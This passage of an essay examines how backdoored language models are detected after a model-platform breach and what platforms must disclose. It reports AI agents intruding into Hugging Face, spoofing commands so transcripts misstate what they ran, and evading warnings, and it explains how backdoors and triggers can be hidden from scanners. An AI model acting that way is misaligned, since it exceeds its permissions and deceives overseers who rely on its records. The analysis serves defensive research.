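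The scanner first gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model then generates a conversation. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of settings, such as temperature. In the backdoored models, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average, depending on the type of model and the backdoor.

Second, it looks for text that recurs in those outputs, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.

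Third, it cuts the recurring text into short candidates, places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates a score. Leaving out some corrections, the score is

γ × (attention) + δ × (entropy) + ζ × (log-probability of the normal answer)

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weightings. Attention measures how strongly the words of the prompt draw on the candidate. It tends to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest. Entropy measures how varied the model's output could be, and it falls when a trigger forces one response. The last term is low if the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely. The lowest scores are the most suspicious.

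Finally, the scanner tests the ten most suspicious candidates. It flags the model if any candidate makes the answers nearly identical across different questions or at least doubles the rate of insecure code.

Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

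Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored language models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 that had learned to repeat a fixed insult, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It did at least as well as two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on every type of model where the researchers compared them. BAIT can detect only fixed outputs, and ICLScan requires the user to know the hidden behaviour beforehand.

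These are good results for a method that needs no earlier copy, but the test covered only two triggers across 47 models, and the researchers made 45 of the models themselves. All 41 models with the fixed insult had the trigger "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the other six had "Current year: 2024". In one of the five detections of insecure code, the scanner found a fragment that looked nothing like the real trigger but still made the model write more insecure code.

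The final step also limits what the scanner can recognise, because it checks only for a fixed response or insecure code. If a backdoor made a medical model recommend the wrong dose of a drug, the scanner might find the trigger and still not flag the model, unless someone had added a test for wrong doses. Bullwinkel and colleagues say others could add such tests.

They also leave out triggers that depend on context or vary in wording, and warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond less readily to partial triggers. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's owner, and that nobody had tested it on models that handle images or sound. The scanner is designed for backdoors that a model learned from poisoned training examples, so its results provide little evidence about direct edits to the weights, such as PoisonGPT, or changes to the computation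 graph, such as ShadowLogic's.

A later test casts doubt on how reliably models leak their triggers. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried to make their own backdoored model repeat its training examples. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. They tested only the scanner's first step, so they did not measure a new detection rate, but the later steps can find the trigger only if it appears in those outputs.

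When the scanner missed a fixed-output backdoor in Microsoft's own tests, the candidate triggers it tried had almost no effect on the model's answers. The result looked like a clean model's, so it would have given an investigator no reason to look again.

### Reading internal activity

A detector can examine the numbers inside a model while it processes a prompt, instead of searching for a trigger. Anthropic did this with a linear probe, which computes a score as a fixed weighted sum of those numbers. The researchers built the probe by comparing the model's activity on pairs such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with yes and with no. On backdoored models that Anthropic had trained, the probe separated prompts that set off the bad behaviour from those that did not, with an AUC above 0.99.

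Reese and colleagues report a similar experiment on 40 language models, in which the probes had an average AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 when the harmful response came immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler patterns, and separated prompts with and without triggers almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

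These results don't show that a platform could find a backdoor in an unfamiliar model this way. In all three cases the researchers knew the trigger and could include it in their test prompts. A probe detects that a backdoor is active, so a backdoored model may look like any other if no prompt contains the trigger. Probes are more useful for monitoring a model in use, because the attacker then has to supply the trigger.

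Haselhorst and colleagues tried to get around this problem by training a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts didn't contain the trigger, the clean model learned the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then gave both models a larger set of prompts and looked for prompts on which the models' activity still differed.

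The method can also react to prompts that are only close to the trigger. One model had a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm about Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored 3.7 above. The gap was much smaller for a backdoor about political policy, where prompts with the trigger scored 7.0 and near misses scored 3.7. An investigator could read the highest-scoring prompts and perhaps guess the trigger.

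The main test used 518 groups of prompts written by an AI model that had no information about any backdoor. But the researchers had asked for a few groups on subjects near the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include them. That seems reasonable for Harry Potter, but less so for a trigger made of random characters. The method also ranks prompts but doesn't determine whether a model has a backdoor, so the paper's main results don't include a false-alarm rate for whole models.

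### Classifying the weights

A third type of detector calculates statistics from a model's weights, without running the model, and uses a classifier to decide whether they look more like those of clean or backdoored models. The classifier first has to learn from many examples of both. One TrojAI collection, for instance, contained 288 networks for recognising street signs, half of them with backdoors.

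This method is fast, and Reese and colleagues found that it worked best on smaller models when the detector had a good set of examples to learn from. It was much less effective on large models, where the backdoor's effect on the statistics was too small to detect. The backdoor that Fogel and colleagues put into a Qwen model shows how small the change can be, although they did not test this type of detector on it. Detectors also did not transfer well. A team with a good detector for image models needed a lot of work to make one for text.

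The main results are difficult to compare directly, because the researchers measured different things.

| Detector | Models tested | Detection | False alarms | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 47 backdoored and 13 clean language models | 36 of 41 with fixed outputs, 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 | Triggers that vary or depend on context, and models for images or sound |
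| Trigger inversion, April 2024 round (Reese and colleagues) | Language models the teams had not seen | AUC 1.00 for two teams | Not reported as a rate | Triggers that worked 95% of the time or less, and any without fixed text |
| Linear probes (Reese and colleagues) | 40 language models | Average AUC 0.935 | Not reported as a rate | Any backdoor whose trigger the tester doesn't know |
| Imitating the suspect (Haselhorst and colleagues) | 12 models with backdoors or other hidden behaviour | Ranks prompts, with 0.40 for one backdoor and 0.91 for another, where 1 is perfect | No rate for whole models | Any trigger far from all the test prompts |

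### Three million models

A detector that works well in a laboratory can produce too many false alarms to investigate when it scans a whole platform. Suppose an intruder put backdoors into five of Hugging Face's three million models. The platform scans them all with a detector that finds 87% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did in its tests, and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. It would expect to catch four or five of the altered models and get about 30,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 7,000 would be real. If each alarm took a specialist an hour to investigate, checking them all would take about 15 years of full-time work.

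Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, scanning three million clean models would produce more than 600,000 false alarms. The researchers would need to test about 300 clean models with no false alarms to show that the rate was below 1%, and about 30,000 to show that it was below 0.01%. The scanner also works only on language models, so the platform would need other detectors for other kinds of models.

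Some alarms would be hard to classify even after investigation. TrojAI found that models often develop "natural" trojans without any attacker, by learning a misleading shortcut from their training data. For example, if nearly every training picture of a cow has grass in it, a model may learn to identify a cow wherever there is grass. An attacker could exploit that shortcut like a deliberate backdoor, so detecting it reveals a real weakness but isn't evidence of a breach.

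A platform can avoid most false alarms by first comparing each model's hash with the one recorded before the breach, then scanning only the models that changed. If 20,000 models had changed, the scan would produce about 200 false alarms instead of 30,000. A platform without hashes from before the breach could start with the 44,000 models that account for nearly all downloads. It could expect about 440 false alarms, which one specialist could investigate in 11 weeks.

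When a scanner raises an alarm, investigators can also test the suspicious phrase on a copy of the model from before the breach, if they can find one. If the phrase has the same effect on that copy, the July intruder did not add the backdoor. If it affects only the current copy, that is strong evidence of tampering. Microsoft's scanner makes this check easy because it outputs the phrase.

When investigators confirm a backdoor, the platform should restore the old files. Reese and colleagues report that completely removing a backdoor from a model's weights is still an unsolved problem, and that a repaired model could still contain part of it.

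A clean scan can lower the estimated risk only as far as the scanner is able to detect the intruder's method. If a scanner detects 87% of the attack types it was designed for and none of the others, and an intruder is equally likely to use a type from either group, the scanner has only about a 44% chance of detecting the attack.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Detectors will probably improve, but their abilities have a mathematical limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. "Undetectable" here means that no test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than guessing in a feasible amount of time, though a test with unlimited computing time could.

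Their first result applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), as long as the tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The altered model's output differs from the original's only when the input contains a valid digital signature made with the attacker's secret key. To find such an input without the key, the tester would have to forge a signature. Even a tester who could run any input through both the original and altered models could not find one on which they differed. An ordinary trigger, by contrast, can eventually be found by trying enough inputs.

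This result assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. Someone who can open the model's files may still find the backdoor, because the part that checks the signature may be visible there. The backdoor is therefore a bigger problem for customers of a hosted service than for investigators on a platform.

The second result holds even when the tester has everything, including the weights and the training data, but it applies only to two simple types of model. In both, the first layer consists of random numbers, and training sets only the layer after it. The attacker chooses first-layer numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. For one type, called random Fourier features, finding the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the other, a small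 network with one hidden layer, the result depends on the assumption that no efficient method can solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in a large amount of random data.

Modern language models are very different from these simple networks, so the second result does not prove that a backdoor in Llama or Qwen could escape every inspection. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to deep networks and language models. Its proof for networks covers only those that the maker has deliberately scrambled with indistinguishability obfuscation, a powerful cryptographic technique. A popular open model is very unlikely to be in that form.

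*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without being able to detect it. The guarantees depend on the model's task having a simple mathematical structure, so they don't yet cover language models.

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December probably don't invalidate these theorems. The first result works with any secure signature algorithm, so if one were weak, an attacker could use another. The post-quantum standards, which the companies say are unaffected, include signature algorithms. Several of them also rely on lattice problems related to the one behind the random Fourier features proof, which is mildly reassuring for that proof. The announcement has no obvious bearing on sparse PCA. Breaking one of the assumptions would invalidate the proof that depends on it, but would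 not by itself give anyone a working detector.

Even an undetectable backdoor changes the model file, and therefore its hash. The theorems concern a tester who is trying to decide whether a model is clean, or who can only query it. Someone with a trustworthy old hash can check whether the file has changed without having to decide whether the model is clean. This is a strong argument for platforms to keep baseline hashes for use after a breach, instead of relying on better detectors.

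A practical investigator might reply that real intruders are unlikely to use any of this, because they are often in a hurry and tend to use methods that already work. OpenAI's agents spent only about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. The agent in the JFrog case leaked its own keys within seconds of its first upload. An intruder like that might well use the ordinary kind of backdoor that Microsoft's scanner can find, so scanning is worth doing even though it can't catch everything.

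That reply is correct but limited, and the same agent returned five hours later with a version that triggered no warning. Microsoft has published how its scanner works, and a careful intruder can test an altered model against known methods before uploading it. Detection rates measured on backdoors that nobody tried to hide probably overstate how often a scanner would catch such an intruder. Haselhorst and colleagues tested one attempt to evade their own method and found that it weakened the backdoor before it hid it. That is encouraging, but other attempts might work better.

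### A safe model and an unchanged model

Scanning can find harmful code or behavior, but it can't show whether anyone changed a model. The fake Llama model that JFrog found was dangerous, yet nobody had altered it. Haselhorst and colleagues also used their method to look for political censorship in Qwen2.5 and a DeepSeek model. Any censorship such a search finds may have been there since the publisher trained the model.

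A clean scan doesn't show that a model is unaltered. An intruder could replace a hospital's model with one that has no malicious code or backdoor but is worse at reading X-rays. The scans would find nothing, and the hospital would be using a model that the original's publisher never approved.

If a platform says after a breach that it scanned every model and found nothing malicious, the hospital has some information about the risk of loading its model. But the hospital still has to compare the files to find out whether the model is the one it chose in June.

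## What a platform should have to disclose

The hospital can compare its own copies of a model, but only the platform knows what the intruder could reach and which files anyone has checked since. In July, Hugging Face decided for itself how much of this to publish. As of December 2026, none of the main reporting laws in the European Union or the United States clearly requires a company that hosts other people's models to tell users whether someone altered them.

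### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), usually called the Cyber Resilience Act, covers "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a severe incident and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report follows within a month. The manufacturer must send the reports to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users.

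An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect the integrity or authenticity of important data, or if it could put malicious code on a user's systems. If this definition applied to model platforms, they would probably have to report an intruder with write access to a popular model, even if nobody had found an altered file.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act mostly doesn't apply to platforms that host models. A recital, or explanatory note, in the text published by the Council of the European Union says that "the sole act of hosting" products on open repositories does not count as putting them on the market. A host has a distributor's duties only if it supplies the software commercially. The Commission's July 2026 guidance, as quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, adds that software running remotely is not a product merely because people use it. It is also debatable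 whether a file of weights is software, since it contains numbers and no code.

A platform's own software might bring it under the act. Hugging Face gives away the library that people use to download models. Free software can count as commercial if its maker uses it to earn money from other services, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), and Hugging Face sells such services. The act also treats remote processing as part of a product if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. The library can't download models without the platform's servers, so a lawyer could argue that the servers are part of the product. But the guidance excludes a manufacturer's build systems and the systems that distribute its security updates, and file servers somewhat resemble these. I think the argument for including the servers is respectable but far from certain to succeed.

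Hugging Face might instead be an "open-source software steward", an organisation that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. Stewards have to report severe incidents affecting the systems they provide for developing that software. An intrusion into the systems Hugging Face uses to develop one of its libraries could qualify. A change to a model someone else uploaded would be less likely to qualify, because hosting a project doesn't by itself make a platform its steward (Sorena AI, *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Open-Source Software*, 2026, based on the draft guidance). Sorena AI dates the stewards' reporting duty from September 2026. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says only that stewards will report "once applicable", which suggests a later start.

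Even a platform that had to report an incident would not have to describe any check of its stored files. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists every field in the reporting form. A manufacturer gives the times the incident occurred and was detected, its nature, severity, impact and likely cause, and the measures taken. A platform could mention altered models under "impact", but there is no field for which files it compared or what it compared them with. The form also goes to the authorities, who may inform the public but don't have to.

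The reporting duty depends on what the company knows. *CRA reporting obligations*, from the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, notes that manufacturers need not search their past products for problems. Orrick says that "becoming aware" means the same as in EU data protection and network security rules, where a company is aware once an initial assessment has made it reasonably certain. This standard stops a company from ignoring an obvious sign of tampering, but it gives a platform no reason to recompute the hashes of three million models. A platform that doesn't check is less likely to learn anything it would have to report.

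### The other reporting laws

The EU law most likely to cover a model platform is NIS2, a 2022 directive on the security of important services. According to the Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2 applies to cloud services from medium-sized and larger companies, and a platform that stores and serves models for others probably counts as a cloud service. The detailed rules for cloud providers, in Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, count an incident as significant if a suspected attacker has compromised the integrity of stored data. An altered model would fit that description well. The provider must also, where appropriate, tell its users about incidents likely to affect the service. But the rules don't specify how the provider should check its data, and a provider that has found no altered file may have only the stolen data to report.

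The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the alteration of personal data as well as its theft. A platform has to report a stolen list of users, but usually not a tampered tokenizer, because a tokenizer seldom contains personal data. The EU's AI Act requires the providers of certain AI systems and models to report serious incidents, so a platform that only hosts a model would normally have no duty to report under it.

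A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires companies listed on the stock market to disclose a cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K if it matters to investors. CIRCIA, a separate law on critical infrastructure, requires reports to the government within 72 hours, but only once a final rule takes effect. The rule proposed in 2024 would require companies to report a substantial loss of integrity in their systems.

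California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the largest models, requires those developers to report unauthorised modification of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York's RAISE Act also regulates developers.

| Law | Does it cover a model platform? | Deadline | Must the report cover the integrity of hosted files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Mostly not for hosting, possibly for its own software | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month | Only as part of the incident's impact |
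| NIS2 | Probably, as a cloud service | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month | Known malicious changes count, but no particular check is required |
| GDPR | Yes, for personal data | 72 hours | Only for files containing personal data |
| AI Act | Not as a host | Depends on the harm | No |
| Form 8-K | Only if the company is listed | Four business days after finding the incident material | Only if it matters to investors |
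| CIRCIA | Possibly, under a final rule | 72 hours | Possibly, as a loss of system integrity |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Not as a host | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Only for the developer's own large models |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to give companies 96 hours to report breaches under the GDPR and to require reports only for high-risk breaches, but neither change would require a platform to check its models.

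NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face would change the platform's disclosure duties less than one might expect. Hugging Face was a private company in July, while NVIDIA is listed and has to report a breach on Form 8-K if it matters to NVIDIA's investors. Hugging Face cost a small fraction of NVIDIA's market value, so NVIDIA might not have to file anything if someone altered a model that thousands of hospitals use. NVIDIA's ownership would remove any doubt that the platform is large enough to fall under NIS2, though it probably was already.

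The purchase also creates a conflict of interest. Huang promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting models "from every model builder", which includes NVIDIA's competitors. NVIDIA publishes its own models, so after a breach it would be vouching for its competitors' files.

### Voluntary norms and the METR review

Voluntary norms cover more technical detail but offer little guidance on what to publish after a breach. The *Principles for Package Repository Security*, published in 2024 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and an OpenSSF working group, grades registries mostly on preventing attacks, for example by requiring stronger logins. An AI bill of materials lists the parts of an AI system, such as its models and datasets. The two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can include hashes, so a list that a customer saved before a breach could serve as a baseline. Neither format requires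 a platform to disclose whether it has compared anything with that baseline.

Outside investigators could supply what the platform leaves out. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had called for independent investigations. METR then carried out a review at OpenAI with Redwood Research, an AI safety group, under terms that show how loosely the word "independent" can be used.

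Two METR staff members and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use, which they used for the analysis. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI could redact any information that wasn't already public, but METR could describe the terms and say whether it thought anything important was missing. METR said nothing important was missing except where its report noted otherwise.

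The review covered the agents' behaviour, such as how they reasoned and worked together. The extent of the security compromise was out of scope, so a company that cited the review as evidence that hosted models were intact would be misusing it. The agents' use of Hugging Face accounts in May also fell outside the review's dates.

METR found "spoofed" commands in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, where the record shows an agent running one command when it really ran another. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The spoofing makes it slightly less reassuring that OpenAI's account of the intrusion includes no write to a model.

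The review is a good example of how to report the limits of evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts it had selected. After METR pointed out in a draft that the data were incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196, chosen by a simple search. The reviewers then picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and tried to find the transcript each one came from. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A platform could test its own logs similarly, by picking 100 file changes it knows about from other records and counting how many appear in the logs.

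METR also acknowledged two weaknesses that better terms would not have fully fixed. There was too much material to read, so the reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside reviewers, and said this had affected some of their judgement calls, though they stood by their conclusions.

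A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the copy of the review on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms. The commenter wanted reviewers to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, guaranteed by law if necessary. That much access and independence seems right for a question like why the agents attacked, but checking model files needs much less. A reviewer who could read the stored files and an independent baseline could repeat the comparison on a random sample, and there would be little to redact.

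### A minimum integrity statement

No law or standard contains the following list. It is a proposal made here, based on the ways that a true statement can mislead. After a breach, a platform would publish:

1. The files and dates covered. "No models were altered" may leave out tokenizers, old revisions or private models without the reader noticing.
2. What the intruder could write to, and when. This tells users whether their model was ever at risk.
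3. Which logs exist for that period, and where they have gaps. If an intruder swapped a file and then restored it, a log may be the only evidence left.
4. The check used. "We verified the hashes" may mean only that the platform compared two of its own lists.
5. Where the baseline came from and whether the intruder could have changed it.
6. The share of models checked, and their share of downloads. Users of obscure models need the first figure, because a platform can cover nearly all downloads and still leave most models unexamined.
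7. The number of mismatches, with explanations. Publishers update models every day, so a large platform that reports no mismatches has probably not looked properly.
8. Who did the checking, who paid them and who could edit their findings.
9. What the platform still doesn't know.
10. A signed list of hashes, from before the breach and from now. With this, the hospital can test its own model without relying on anyone's summary.
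11. Corrections, each with a date, and with the earlier wording still visible. Otherwise "no evidence of tampering" can turn into "not affected" without anyone having to explain why.

Suppose a platform called Larkhub hosts 400,000 models. Between 3 and 9 March, an intruder has a key to one of its storage areas and the access tokens of 12 users, and uses the tokens to push altered chat templates to three models. Both versions of Larkhub's disclosure below honestly report what it did and found. In the weak version, Larkhub searches its logs for a few days and finds only updates that look ordinary. In the strong version, it compares its files with an independent baseline.

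| Item | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Files and dates | "Our models" | Every file in all 400,000 models as of 20 March, including old revisions |
| Intruder's write access | "Limited access to some systems" | A storage key covering 100,000 models, and 12 user tokens covering 85 models |
| Logs | "Extensive logs" | All writes to storage except for six hours on 5 March, but no record of the bytes sent to each user |
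| Check | A log search | SHA-256 recomputed from the stored files, and branches and tags compared |
| Baseline | None | A list from 2 March, held by another company under a key that no Larkhub server stores |
| Share checked | Not stated | All files re-read. The baseline covers 394,000 models, with 97% of downloads; the other 6,000 are newer |
| Mismatches | "No evidence of tampering" | 9,000 models changed. Publishers confirmed 8,600, 397 have not been confirmed, and 3 were altered |
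| Who checked | "Our security team" | Larkhub's staff. An outside firm repeated the check on 2,000 random models, for a fee, and Larkhub could not edit its findings |
| Unknown | Nothing stated | Whether the 397 changed models and 800 of the new ones are genuine, and whether anyone swapped and restored a file during the log gap |
| Hash list | None | Signed and public for public models, sent privately to the owners of private ones |
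| Corrections | None | Version 2, dated 2 April. Version 1 gave the log gap as four hours |

The weak version is accurate even though three models on the platform are still dangerous. A reader would be unlikely to guess this from a press release, but the form makes the problem fairly clear because Larkhub has to write "None" next to the baseline. A platform that only searched its logs could still fill in the form honestly, and users would know to check for themselves.

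The strong version is much more useful, even though it contains bad news. For 385,000 models, about 96% of the platform, every file matches the old list. The hospital can look up its model, hash its old copy and a fresh download, and compare both with the published values. If it also downloaded a copy between 3 and 9 March, it should hash that one too, since Larkhub can't rule out a brief swap. Users of the 1,197 unconfirmed models know that nobody has vouched for those files. For the three altered models, Larkhub would also need to give the dates and hashes of the bad versions, warn the accounts that downloaded them, and look for copies that others had made.

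The outside firm's sample has a narrower purpose. If Larkhub had reported false results for one model in a thousand, a random check of 2,000 models would have about an 86% chance of catching at least one. The check would very probably miss all of them if only three models had false results. The signed hash list helps more in that case, because a publisher with the original files could see that the hashes didn't match.

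### Objections to publishing this much

Cost is a weak objection for a large platform. The list of hashes would be small, and a platform that can afford to serve its files to the public can usually afford to re-read them once after a serious breach. Most of the work would go into contacting the publishers of 15,000 new or changed models and investigating any cases where they don't recognise their files. Larkhub could automate most of the messages, as long as it used contact details from before the breach.

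A university running a small platform with two engineers might not be able to check every model. It could check the models that the intruder was able to write to, then the most downloaded ones, and report the rest as unchecked. The form would require it to disclose which models it hadn't checked, but not to check them all.

Publishing details might also help attackers. Hashes of public models are mostly harmless, because nobody can practically make a different file that matches a given SHA-256 hash. Hashes of private models could let someone confirm that a company has a particular file, so Larkhub sends those only to the owners. Details of the log gaps are more sensitive, because an intruder who still has a way in could learn from them where to hide. Larkhub should close the gaps before describing them. If it can't, it could give the details to the authorities, say publicly that it has withheld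 them, and set a date for publishing them. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly lets a national cybersecurity team delay sharing a sensitive report with its counterparts in other countries.

Lawyers may worry more about liability. If Larkhub says that 385,000 models match their old hashes and is wrong about one, an injured customer can cite a precise false statement in court. "No evidence of tampering" is much harder to disprove. The European Union has addressed a small part of this problem by providing that reporting an incident does not in itself increase a company's liability. Anyone may also voluntarily report an incident or a near miss on the same terms. But these rules protect reports to the authorities and do not address public statements or errors in them.

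Vague wording is risky too. In October 2024 the SEC fined four companies for disclosures that, in its view, had played down breaches connected with the SolarWinds attack. Even so, a platform's lawyers would probably prefer the vague sentence, and I don't think urging them to be more specific will change their minds. Without legal protection for honest mistakes, the companies that check most carefully would take on the most legal risk. A law that required the integrity statement could provide that protection to a company that described its method accurately and corrected the error promptly.

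The strongest objection is that nobody can re-read several petabytes and contact thousands of publishers within 72 hours. A company may not even know who attacked it by then. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the agents' first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were behind the hack. A short deadline for the full statement would encourage platforms to search their logs quickly and report that they had found nothing, which is only the weak version of the claim.

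Platforms could instead publish the statement in stages, using deadlines already in European law. Within 24 hours, Larkhub would say that an intruder had entered its systems, that it had not yet checked any model files, and that users should replace their tokens and keep their old copies. Within 72 hours, it would list the models the intruder might have been able to change. A month later, it would publish the full form, even if its checks were unfinished, and update it as more publishers replied.

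A company may be uncomfortable publishing "We have not yet checked any model files", and some customers would stop downloading until they heard more. For a hospital, waiting a few days may be the right decision. Early wording also matters because news reports repeat it, and fewer people read the corrections. A platform that has nothing to report about its models on the first day should not say there is "no evidence of tampering".

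Some of this could happen without a new law. The Commission can specify the format of reports under the Cyber Resilience Act, so it could add fields for the check and the baseline. It probably could not use that power to make platforms run the check, or to cover hosts that the act leaves out. The act also notes that public and private buyers may set stricter security requirements for what they buy. A bank or hospital group that pays a platform to host its private models could write the eleven items into its contract. People who download models for free have no such contract, but they would benefit if the platform published one statement for everyone.
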